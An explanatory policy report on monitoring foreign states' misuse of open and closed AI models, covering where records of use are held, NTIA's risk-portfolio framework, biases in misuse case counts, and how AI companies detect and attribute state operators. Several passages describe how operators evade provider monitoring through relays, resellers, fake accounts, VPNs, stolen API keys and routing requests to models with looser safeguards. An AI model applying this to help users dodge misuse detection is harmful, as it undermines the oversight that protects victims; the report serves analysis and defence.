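# Monitoring how foreign states misuse open and closed AI models, and what it can tell policymakers about model release

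## Who can see how an AI model is used

State misuse of AI is the use of a model by or for a foreign government in hacking, covert influence, repression or weapons work. AI companies, security firms and intelligence agencies look for it. Governments want the findings partly because they repeatedly have to decide whether a developer should be free to publish a very capable model for anyone to download. What these groups can find depends heavily on where the model runs.

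A hacker who works for a foreign intelligence service might open an account with an American AI company to get help with malicious code. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, for example, the company collects a user's name, email address, phone number and payment details, the IP address and time of each visit, and everything the user types and the model returns. Some of this information will be false, since a professional may well use a stolen card and a rented server in a third country, but an investigator can still work with it. If the hacker instead downloads a comparable model and runs it on an office computer, the company that made the model receives none of this information.

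Who can see how a model is used depends on who has its weights, the numerical values that the model acquires in training and that determine its output for a given input. A closed model is one whose developer guards the weights. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, described the usual arrangement for such models in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024): inference, the running of a trained model to get an output, happens on servers the developer controls, and users reach the model through a web page or an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

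For monitoring, whether a model is hosted or self-hosted matters more than whether it is open-weight or closed. A hosted model, which can be either open-weight or closed, runs on a provider's servers and can leave records there. A self-hosted model is an open-weight model that runs on computers the user controls.

### From closed to open

The openness gradient is the range of ways a developer can release a model. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, divides it into seven levels. At Level 0, nobody outside the developer can use the model. At Level 1, the developer publishes a technical paper about it. Level 2 lets people query the model, and Level 3 lets researchers examine its components further on the developer's servers. From Level 4 onwards, people can download the model. They must register or apply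 first at Level 4 but not at Level 5, and at Level 6 every component is freely available. At Levels 2 and 3, the developer can keep logs and withdraw access. At Level 4 it may know who has a copy, but at Level 5 it can count downloads without knowing much about who made them.

Registration is a weak check. Meta began taking applications for its LLaMA model in February 2023, and Brammer recounts that the weights were circulating online a week later. Even if the weights do not leak, a sign-up form can record who obtained a model but cannot constrain what that person does with it. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) makes this point about software for producing abusive images, and it applies equally to spies.

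Brammer also rated six kinds of risk at each level of access. For malicious use, the rating starts at low, then rises to low-medium with queries, medium with research access, medium-high for both kinds of download and high for fully open models. The ratings draw on staff research, interviews, a survey and a working group's closed meetings, not on a count of incidents. Where the literature was lacking, they rest on the group's judgement. Brammer also held that unknowns amplify risk, so the ratings may rise partly because the use of more open models is harder to see. That approach is defensible in a cautious assessment, but it means the ratings are not evidence that states actually misuse downloadable models more.

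Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, drew a single line instead, at the wide availability of weights, and gave five properties that set open models apart:

- Access is broader, because restrictions on who may use the weights are hard to enforce.
- Users can customise the model far more, and can train away its safety behaviour.
- Users can adapt and run it on their own hardware, without sending data to the developer.
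- The developer cannot take back copies that are already out.
- The developer cannot monitor or moderate use.

Several of these properties are also benefits. For example, the one that lets a hospital keep patient records on site also lets a military unit do the same with its prompts.

In the last item on the list, "cannot monitor" refers only to the developer. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that inference on open weights can happen on the user's own machines, on a general cloud service, or on a platform that specialises in hosting models. By default, the developer sees nothing in any of these places, but someone else might.

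### Who holds the records

Brammer's levels describe what a developer makes available, but not where the model runs. The table below covers both, as well as resold closed models and governments that have their own model.

| Step | Who holds records of use | Who can cut off access | Who could be compelled to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | The developer | The developer |
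| Restricted partners | The developer, and each partner for its own staff | The developer | The developer and the partners |
| Chat service or API | The developer; a business that builds on the API knows its own users | The developer, or that business | The developer or the business |
| Resale through a cloud platform | The cloud company for account and billing; prompts depend on its terms with the developer | The cloud company; the developer through its contract | The cloud company first |
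| Open weights on a third-party host | The host | The host, for its own service only | The host, if a court can reach it |
| Self-hosted weights on rented machines | The cloud company for the rental, seldom for the prompts | The cloud company, until the user rents elsewhere | The cloud company, for rental records |
| Self-hosted weights on the user's machines | The user | Nobody | Nobody but the user |
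| A state's own model | The state and its contractors | The state | Nobody whom a foreign court can reach |

The models at the top of the table have few users, and the developer knows who they are. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities and gave it only to selected organisations. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites this as the strictest kind of safeguard. A foreign intelligence service that wanted such a model would need an insider, a careless partner or a stolen copy of the weights. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. A stolen model would in effect belong at the bottom of the table, since the thief could run it as privately as any downloaded model.

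Chat services and APIs produce the fullest records of how models are used, and these records are getting fuller. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, a trade-press article, describes one company's move towards checking who its users are. But many people reach a model through another firm's product, and Anthropic's consumer policy does not cover data that it processes for commercial customers. In such cases, the firm offering the product knows the user, while the developer may see a state operator's activity as slightly more traffic from an ordinary client.

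When a cloud platform resells a model, it adds another layer between the developer and the user. The buyer signs a contract with the cloud company and pays its bills. Whether the developer ever sees a prompt depends on the agreement between the two companies, so outsiders can't safely assume either way.

When a third-party host runs an open-weight model, the original developer cannot see how it is used, but the host knows which model each customer is running. Kapoor and colleagues thought developers might therefore arrange some monitoring with hosts. However, if one host expels a customer, the customer can run the same weights on another. If the host is in the state doing the hacking, its logs may be complete but of no use to anyone outside that state. The same is true of a closed model run by a company in that state.

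Self-hosted models can run on the user's own hardware or on rented cloud machines, a distinction made in *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). Renting still requires an account with the cloud provider, which gives the provider a name and payment details, though these may be false, and a record of how many processors the customer rented and for how long. These records would not normally show what the customer asked the model. When the model runs on the user's own hardware, no cloud provider has even these records.

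Running a large model locally takes money and skill, but this is a small obstacle for a government. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the processors for DeepSeek v3, a leading open-weight model of early 2025, cost about $256,000, not including servers. Small models derived from its successor ran on a personal computer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the Chinese safety group Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, concludes that the added risk from open weights at the frontier lies mostly with well-resourced actors, because they are the ones who can serve and retrain the biggest models. State services clearly fit this description, though they would be using somewhat weaker models. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight models it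 tested in 2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking tasks.

Outside observers can monitor self-hosted use only indirectly. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for patterns in the abuse of comparable hosted models, checking modified versions that people post publicly, and sharing warnings about incidents, but they concede that none of these measures closes the gap. Some developers also watermark their models' output. According to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, police who find a watermarked image on a seized device can tell which model made it. This is less useful against foreign intelligence services, whose computers police can rarely seize.

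A model can also move from one row to another. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened it to wider use and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The company could not keep learning about users who switched to a downloaded copy, whatever it had learned about them earlier.

### From a company's records to a government's

Investigators do not automatically have access to the logs a company keeps. Under its law enforcement policy, OpenAI (2025) requires American agencies to present a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent for account data, and a valid warrant for the content of conversations, except in emergencies. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 224 requests for non-content data in the second half of 2025, of which 146 led to disclosure, and 75 requests for content, of which 62 did. In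 the first half of 2026 the company received 620 and 146 requests respectively, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic received only 20 non-content requests and two content requests in the second half of 2025, and it asks agencies to go directly to its customers where they can. These totals cover all kinds of law enforcement, and probably very few of the requests concern a foreign intelligence service.

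OpenAI asks that a request identify the user account unambiguously, which an agency hunting for unknown state hackers cannot do. The agency might instead start from a prompt and demand to know who typed it. Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for internet law, calls this a reverse prompt warrant. It asked how OpenAI would apply its policy to a warrant that matched several users, and how far back the company could search. In practice, an agency without a lead depends on the company to notice something first and come forward. Anthropic's terms, for example, allow it to disclose data when it judges this necessary for someone's safety or to protect against fraud, and AI companies have published cases of state users since 2024.

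### Threat assessment, attribution and marginal risk

A threat assessment is an official judgement of what an adversary can do, intends to do and is doing. Capability, intent and activity call for different evidence. A laboratory test can show that a model helps a competent user break into a network, but not whether a particular government has tried. Analysts also attach a level of confidence to each judgement. American agencies rate confidence as high, moderate or low, according to the quality and quantity of the sources. They rate likelihood separately, so an analyst can judge something very likely but have low confidence in that estimate. With self-hosted models, analysts may have high confidence that a country's hackers could run a leading open-weight model, but much less confidence about whether they do. AI developers make a cruder assessment before a release, when they decide which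 adversaries to worry about. Zhang found that developers often leave these assumptions unstated, and proposed describing each adversary by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon.

Attribution is a judgement, with a stated level of confidence, about who is behind an activity. An investigator may trace an attack to a machine, then to the people who operated it, then to the government that gave them their orders, and the evidence tends to get weaker at each step. Hosted models help identify the operators, because accounts, payments and working hours provide clues about them. With a self-hosted model, the investigator has to start from the victim's network. Working out whether the intruders used a model, and which one, is a separate problem, so a government can be quite sure who broke in without knowing what wrote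 the code.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model's release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. NTIA, which went on to recommend that the US government monitor open models before deciding on restrictions, set three comparisons. The risk has to be greater than the same kind of model would pose with its weights kept private, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and additional to the risk from open weights already in circulation, which no restriction can recall. Early studies mostly fell short of this sort of test. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues examined seven analyses of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out a weakness in the test, which is that a series of releases can each add a small, acceptable risk but together add a large one.

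An estimate of an open model's marginal risk should also account for who can see how the model is used. Suppose a propaganda office already gets serviceable posts from a commercial chatbot. A new open-weight model that writes equally well would not improve what the office can produce, but the office could switch to it, and the chatbot company would lose its chance to notice the misuse. An estimate based only on the quality of the posts would miss this loss. Kapoor and colleagues' approach can include it, because they want analysts to count the safeguards on closed models among the existing defences. They also doubt that those safeguards always work. A company that sees every prompt may still be unable to tell whether someone looking for software flaws is a hacker or a defender.

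## What monitoring would have to show to guide release policy

A government that monitors AI misuse to guide decisions about model releases needs to settle in advance which findings would change those decisions. NTIA proposed a way to do this in its July 2024 report, which President Biden had requested in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The agency considered restricting the publication of model weights, promoting openness, or monitoring the risks while keeping the ability to step in. It chose monitoring because it thought there was too little evidence to show either that the country needed restrictions or that it never would. It also argued that a ban would leave researchers and regulators with fewer open models to learn from, and so with even less evidence.

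### Collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, act

NTIA's *Recommendations*, a chapter of the report, sets out the policy. The government would collect evidence by encouraging audits of leading models, requiring them where it had the authority, and conducting and funding research, including on how people use the models. It would also keep a risk portfolio of specific ways future open-weight models might cause harm, including unlikely ones. Each entry needs at least one leading indicator, a threshold for each, and a set of policy responses that could reduce the risk. When an indicator reaches its threshold, officials should consider one of the responses but don't have to adopt it.

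A leading indicator is a measurement that warns of harm before it happens. NTIA's main example is how capable the best closed models are, since open-weight models are likely to match them within months or years. Other indicators could be social, such as how widely people have adopted a system or how easily they can buy certain physical materials. Early warning matters because nobody can recall weights after release. But NTIA noted that most research examines models already released and reveals little about the next one, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model may appear only after its release.

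To evaluate the evidence, officials would track what NTIA called the policymaking runway, the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it. During that time, they can study the capability while a company still controls access to it. After that, restricting open weights achieves much less. In 2024, commenters gave the agency very different estimates of the runway's length. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, counted about 28 months between OpenAI's GPT-2 and an open model that came close to it, but only about eight between GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. Meta thought no general estimate was possible. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, suggested that growing costs and secrecy might lengthen the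 runway.

It probably makes more sense to measure the runway separately for each skill, as Britain's AI Security Institute did for hacking. The length of the runway also limits how useful misuse reports can be. If investigators take a year to find, confirm and attribute a case on a closed model, and open models catch up in six months, the report comes too late to inform the decision about releasing that capability.

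NTIA warned against setting thresholds by size alone. Biden's order had defined the models of concern partly as those with tens of billions of parameters, or weights. Meta then released an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests. NTIA listed ten factors for officials to consider, including a model's training data, how many people use it or are affected by it, and its measured performance on particular tasks.

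If an indicator crosses its threshold, the government could keep a model from the public altogether, allow only hosted access to it, or require the platforms that distribute models to keep certain weights off their sites. It could also leave access to the model unchanged and act downstream, for instance by improving email filters against targeted phishing or by controlling dangerous materials. NTIA wanted officials to consider intervening once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, and to require significant evidence before restricting access. It added that such restrictions would depend heavily on other countries agreeing to similar measures.

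### The worked scenario

The report's appendix works through one entry for a risk portfolio, the risk that AI models enable more people to build a weapon, and in smaller teams, making an attack by someone inside the United States more likely. NTIA picked two indicators: how much specialist training a person still needs when a model is helping, and where that person can get the materials. To find the levels, experts would try to misuse the leading open and closed models and judge how much help they got. The table gives the responses that NTIA would have officials consider for each combination of levels. "Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of certain classes, "materials" means restricting specific materials, and "tuning" means security controls on customers who retrain closed models with sensitive data.

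| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or tuning | Models, materials or tuning | Models, materials or tuning | Materials or tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or tuning | Models, materials or tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
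| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or tuning | Models, materials or tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

Under NTIA's grid, if a person with a relevant master's degree could make the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the agency in charge should consider restricting either the models or the materials. NTIA meant the grid to illustrate a way of deciding and did not propose these thresholds for real use. The grid is still attractive because experts can fill it in by testing models and examining supply chains, without first having to catch someone making a weapon.

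The grid would not work for foreign states. A government already employs people with doctorates and can obtain regulated materials, so it would always fall in the bottom right-hand corner, where the recommended response is to do nothing. An entry on state hacking would need different indicators, perhaps the hours of expert work that a model saves in an intrusion, or the number of victims that one team can handle at once. Confirmed cases of misuse are another possible indicator, but they are much harder to interpret than they look.

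### What became of the framework

NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks from AI models. A large part of its advice was to build that capacity, which would take engineers, social scientists and lawyers in several agencies, and the money to pay them. The agency also expected monitoring to burden companies, especially small ones, and said that compulsory disclosures could be intrusive.

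President Trump revoked the order behind the report on returning to office in January 2025, less than six months after the report came out. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on encouraging open-weight models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, the plan directs NTIA to convene meetings to get more small and medium-sized businesses to use such models.

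Parts of NTIA's approach continued elsewhere. The agency had counted on the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the House Science Committee (2026) listed evaluations of both American and adversary AI systems among its tasks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that CAISI also has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, a process that began under Biden. The reasoning behind leading indicators also continued in the White House's AI Action Plan. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* quotes the plan's description of the risks in American frontier models as a likely "preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

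The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, comes closest to setting an indicator with a threshold. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and has the director of the National Security Agency determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Compared with NTIA's plan, it covers only one kind of risk, uses a threshold the public cannot see, and relies on a voluntary response.

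It may also leave out open models. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the vetting would not apply to them, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy. If that is right, the government will learn when closed models gain a dangerous skill, which marks the start of the runway. But the order does not require any agency to find out when open models catch up, though CAISI's tests of foreign systems could help.

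Several other American monitoring efforts address a different problem. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Action Plan has CAISI look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems that Americans use. In November 2026, officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June proposed a Pentagon cell to follow China's progress in advanced AI for military and intelligence purposes. That is closer to monitoring state misuse, but tracking how good a country's models are would not by itself show which models its hackers use.

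### Why raw case counts mislead

NTIA once drew a conclusion from actual cases. OpenAI had told the agency about disrupting state-linked hackers who used ChatGPT, and credited this partly to the model being closed. NTIA observed that these hackers had used a closed model and inferred that adversaries might do so even when open ones were available. That inference is fair, since a single case is enough to show that some state users choose closed models, though not what most of them choose.

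How far a count can go wrong depends on the detection rate, the share of real cases that an observer discovers:

Expected observed cases = real cases × detection rate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that foreign states run 100 operations with AI help in a year. Operators use closed models in 60 of them, of which observers detect 30%, and self-hosted open models in the other 40, of which observers detect 2%. On average, observers will see 60 × 0.30 = 18 cases with closed models and 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 with open ones. Open models will then appear to account for about 4% of the misuse (0.8 out of 18.8), when their true share is 40%.

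The error comes entirely from the ratio between the two detection rates. Closed-model cases are 15 times as likely to be detected, so observers see 22.5 of them for every self-hosted one, although the real ratio is 1.5 to 1. Collecting more reports of the same kind would not help. With ten times as many operations and the same detection rates, the apparent share of self-hosted cases would still be about 4%, and analysts might well feel more confident in it.

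A gap this wide is plausible because detecting state misuse takes more steps when a model is self-hosted. The company that runs a closed model has to notice a suspicious account and then link it to a state. If it noticed 60% of these accounts and linked half of those to a state, it would detect 30% of cases. With a self-hosted model, somebody has to discover the intrusion, realise that a model played a part, work out that the model was self-hosted, and then link the operation to a state. With invented success rates of 40%, 20%, 50% and 50% for these steps, investigators would detect 2% of cases.

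At the rates in the example, any threshold based on the number of confirmed cases would be far more lenient towards open models, even if it looked neutral. If officials decided to consider restrictions after ten such cases, observers would on average reach that number after about 33 operations with closed models, but only after 500 with self-hosted ones.

### What silence is worth

A lack of confirmed cases can be weak evidence that no misuse is happening. In the example, each of the 40 self-hosted operations has a 98% chance of going unseen. If detections are independent, the chance that observers see none of them is 0.98 to the power 40, or about 45%.

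A year in which monitoring finds no self-hosted operations is weak evidence that there were none. An analyst who first thought 40 operations and none were equally likely should still put the chance of 40 at about 31%. By the usual statistical convention, which rejects a hypothesis if the evidence would have less than a 5% chance under it, a year without a case would rule out only totals of 149 or more self-hosted operations. For the 60 operations with closed models, the chance of finding none is about one in two billion, so a year without a case would be strong evidence against that many.

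It is also optimistic to assume that each operation is discovered independently, because investigators who find one server often find everything else its owners ran from it. In the extreme case where all 40 operations share the same infrastructure, and investigators discover either all of them or none, the average is still 0.8 cases a year, but the chance of finding none in a given year rises to 98%.

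Dividing the number of observed cases by the detection rate corrects tolerably well for missed cases with closed models, where 18 divided by 0.30 gives the original 60 operations. For self-hosted models, the estimate is zero if observers happen to see no case, 50 if they see one and 100 if they see two. A single mistaken attribution would add 50 operations to the estimate that never took place.

Dividing also requires knowing the detection rate, which is hard to measure because it depends on the cases that nobody found. A company could hire testers to imitate state hackers on its own service and count how many its staff catch, although real state hackers may behave differently. Another method compares the lists of two independent investigators. If one finds 20 operations, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists, then the second found half of the first's cases. This suggests that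 its 15 are about half of all operations, for a total of about 30. Companies that exchange leads are not independent, so their lists overlap more and the estimated total is too low. With self-hosted models, the lists would almost never overlap. Two independent observers who each detected 2% of the 40 operations would share, on average, 0.016 cases.

### When users move

So far the example has assumed that no user switches models. But state hackers may react to monitoring by moving to a less monitored model, which is called displacement. Suppose the companies behind the closed models start banning accounts more aggressively. In one case, 20 of the 60 operations switch to self-hosted models, and in the other, those 20 stop altogether. Detection rates stay the same throughout.

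| Invented case | Closed-model operations | Self-hosted operations | Expected observed cases | Apparent self-hosted share | True self-hosted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bans | 60 | 40 | 18 + 0.8 = 18.8 | 4% | 40% |
| 20 operations move | 40 | 60 | 12 + 1.2 = 13.2 | 9% | 60% |
| 20 operations stop | 40 | 40 | 12 + 0.8 = 12.8 | 6% | 50% |

The number of observed cases falls by about 30% whether the bans stopped a fifth of all the operations or none of them, and the expected counts in the two scenarios differ by less than half a case. A company that reported the fall as a success might be right, but it could not show this from its own figures. To tell the two scenarios apart, someone would have to follow the banned groups and find out what they did next.

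Bans can still be useful when they displace users. A group that moves may have to buy hardware, learn to run a model and accept a weaker one, and some groups will decide it isn't worth the trouble. NTIA's inference from the OpenAI cases suggests that closed models offered enough in 2024 to outweigh the monitoring, unless those hackers didn't expect to be noticed. As open-weight models improve, users have less reason to accept monitoring and may leave closed models without being banned. Companies would then report fewer state users even if their staff were as good at finding them as before.

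Government action can also force users off a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. Any state hackers among them would have had to find another model or do without, and in either case Anthropic would have stopped seeing them on those two models.

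### What would have happened otherwise

To judge whether a developer should release a model, officials need to know what would have happened without it, and even a perfect count of misuse would not show this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that states used one open-weight model in 40 operations. Without it, perhaps the hackers would have used an older open-weight model in 25 of those cases and done nearly as well. In ten they would have turned to a closed model, and in five they would have given up.

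On these figures, the release led to five additional operations. It also lowered the detection rate for ten operations from 30% to 2%, so observers could expect about 2.8 fewer detections. The 25 groups that could have used an older model may have worked somewhat faster with the new one, which is also an effect of the release. Together, these effects are considerably smaller than the 40 additional operations that a simple count would suggest. A simple count can also understate the harm, because a model might lead to no new operations and still do great damage by making existing ones much more effective.

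Nobody can observe what a hacking group would have done if a model had not been released, so analysts have to estimate it. They can look at which tools the group used before the release and what it turned to when a company last banned it. They can also check whether its work improved after the release, and compare it with similar groups that did not adopt the model. None of this is conclusive, because a group may get better by hiring better people, and analysts can only compare groups that investigators have already found, which may well be the careless ones.

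The comparison also has to include time. If another developer would have published an equally capable model six months later, withholding this one delays the hackers by six months at most. That delay may be very useful if defenders use it to repair their software. NTIA recognised that if other countries allow the publication of comparable weights, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. The Hindustan Times reported that by late 2026, Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen were good enough to win American business customers. A foreign intelligence service can download them just as easily. Forty operations with an American open-weight model would be a serious argument against releasing its successor if that successor were well ahead of these alternatives. If it were no better, the hackers would probably carry on with one of them.

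## How companies detect and attribute state misuse of hosted models

Much of what the public knows about state misuse comes from the companies that run the models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on users they have banned. How far a government can rely on these reports depends on how the companies found and identified those users.

### One investigation from start to finish

In May 2026, a classifier at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and better evade the immune system. Classifiers are automated filters that score users' inputs and the model's outputs, and they can stop an exchange or flag it for review. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) follows the case from this first signal to the bans and their aftermath.

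The request alone did not prove harmful intent, since similar experiments can help develop vaccines. Staff looked further because the application suggested that civilians were doing the research but listed a military institute as the location.

Investigators traced the request to a platform that supplied AI models to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic does not offer its service in the countries concerned, so the platform sent its traffic through American servers. It also reached Claude, Anthropic's model, through a service that did not retain prompts. The platform's developers were less careful with their own work. They used Claude outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts, where they wrote about the scientists as their customers. Anthropic probably learned much of what it knows about the platform from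 those accounts.

By the end of May, Anthropic had banned the accounts it could link to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay servers, and notified government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The public report came four months later and did not name the countries or institutions. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm. A government trying to act within the policymaking runway gains more from the private warning than from the published report.

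The operator returned within days. Within weeks, its developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists still reached Claude through partners that retained no data. The developers also changed the platform to send biology requests to models with looser safeguards. Anthropic could see this displacement only because the developers had Claude write much of the code. If they had used another company's model to write code, Anthropic might have noticed only a drop in traffic.

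### How a case begins

Companies find most cases themselves. Anthropic identified seven of the nine influence operations in its September report through its own detection and investigation. The other two began with tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, and one from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned user returning to its service. OpenAI uses both automated systems and human reviewers, and Gizmodo quoted the company as saying it focuses on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

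Staff cannot find such patterns by reading millions of conversations. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced a tool that has Claude do the reading, in four steps:

1. Claude notes features of each conversation, such as its topic, language and number of turns.
2. The system groups similar conversations.
3. Claude gives each group a title and a summary that leave out private details.
4. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

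Analysts using Clio normally see only groups of conversations. If a group's title suggests a breach of the rules, authorised safety staff can review individual accounts. In September 2024, Anthropic used this process to find a network of automated accounts that were writing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke its rules. Clio also found forbidden content in translation requests that the company's classifiers had missed, and showed that the classifiers were wrongly flagging some job seekers' CVs. At the time, Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's results.

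If a propaganda office produces thousands of similar posts, they should appear as a group in Clio. A single careful intelligence officer's conversations may not, because Clio protects privacy by hiding groups with too few users or conversations.

In a pilot in spring 2026, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each used the tool to analyse about 250,000 conversations without seeing the text. Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights that August. The company reported that a badly worded question can lead Claude to sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations. When the tool turns up misuse, Anthropic now routinely passes the aggregated results to its safeguards team. It showed the outside researchers most of these results too, but altered or removed categories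 that described how users got around its safeguards.

### From an account to a government

Once an account looks suspicious, investigators look for other accounts connected to it. Two Chinese surveillance operations in Anthropic's report shared an exit point on a commercial virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides a user's location. In another case, a shared technical identifier linked about 70 fake news sites to one account. Companies also have payment details, but the published cases rarely mention them, perhaps because doing so would help future users avoid detection.

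Companies can also combine clues to infer where users are. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of accounts used to write emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China, not the traditional ones usual in Hong Kong. They worked mostly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "likely originated in China". None of these clues would be enough alone. Someone in Singapore, for example, would keep the same hours and use the same characters, but would not need a VPN to reach ChatGPT.

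A user's employer is harder to identify unless the user names it, so companies are best at identifying indiscreet users. Staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what they did. Their documents also carried official footers, and Anthropic confirmed the roles of several people from public sources.

To link accounts to hacking groups, investigators can compare account data with what security firms already know. In one case from OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The activity overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. Google can make some of these comparisons in-house. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on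 Google's Gemini models and on Mandiant, the Google business that investigates breached networks.

The evidence gets weaker as attribution moves from linking accounts to identifying a state behind them, and the published wording reflects this. In one case, where accounts were used to monitor Chinese dissidents, Anthropic had high confidence that the same actor was behind two groups of accounts. It had medium confidence that this actor was a contractor for government clients rather than a state body. It described those clients only as "likely connected" to state security or the party's influence and propaganda apparatus. A news story that reported the operation as Chinese state activity "with high confidence" would misstate the finding, because that confidence applied to the link between the accounts.

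Companies sometimes do not identify who was responsible. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users whose vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but the company could not establish which institution they belonged to. OpenAI also found that one of the users' social media accounts had shared images from an earlier Chinese operation, but called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". Anthropic judged that a Russian team building software for attack drones were freelancers rather than a state entity, although they claimed to have defence ministry funding. Readers can trust a company's attributions somewhat more when it is willing to leave a case unresolved or rule a state out.

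### Why sophistication gives less away

In its September report, Anthropic says an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, because AI agents now do much of the work that once required specialists. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a clue to state involvement, since writing custom malware and breaking into many organisations at once took a team of specialists, and states were the most likely to employ one.

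Its cases support this. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion gang took data from about 200 customers of one software company. All three used AI agents to write tools, break in and sort through what they stole. Many groups also use free software for running AI agents in attacks, so even when an operation is well organised, the software may be the reason.

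Anthropic argues that intent now separates states from other attackers better than skill does. Investigators have to infer intent from whom the intruders target and what they take. The Russian group stole diplomats' emails and the designs of a drone's vision system, whereas the gang demanded ransoms. But a spy can fake a ransom demand, and some criminals sell stolen documents to governments. Without skill as a check on the other clues, investigators may attribute fewer cases to states, or do so with less confidence.

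Anthropic still sometimes treats sophistication as a sign of state involvement. When it assessed a Chinese user who was researching American microwave weapons, it cited the "breadth and sophistication" of the research as a sign of "state-grade tradecraft". The conclusion may well be right, because the user had described running a small team that wrote defence intelligence reports. But by Anthropic's own argument, a good researcher with Claude could probably have produced much the same work. Anthropic's cases show that some unskilled people can now look like state actors, but it chose those cases for being notable and new, so they don't show how often this happens.

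### What the provider misses

An API key works like a password that lets a program use a customer's account. If someone steals one, the provider's records show the thief's requests under the victim's name and payment details, mixed in with the victim's usual activity. The French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month. A state hacker could do the same, leaving investigators with only the content of the requests and perhaps some unfamiliar network addresses as evidence.

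Resellers make individual users hard to identify by mixing many customers' traffic together. One relay in Anthropic's report served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude for about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The provider can ban the relay but may never learn who its customers were.

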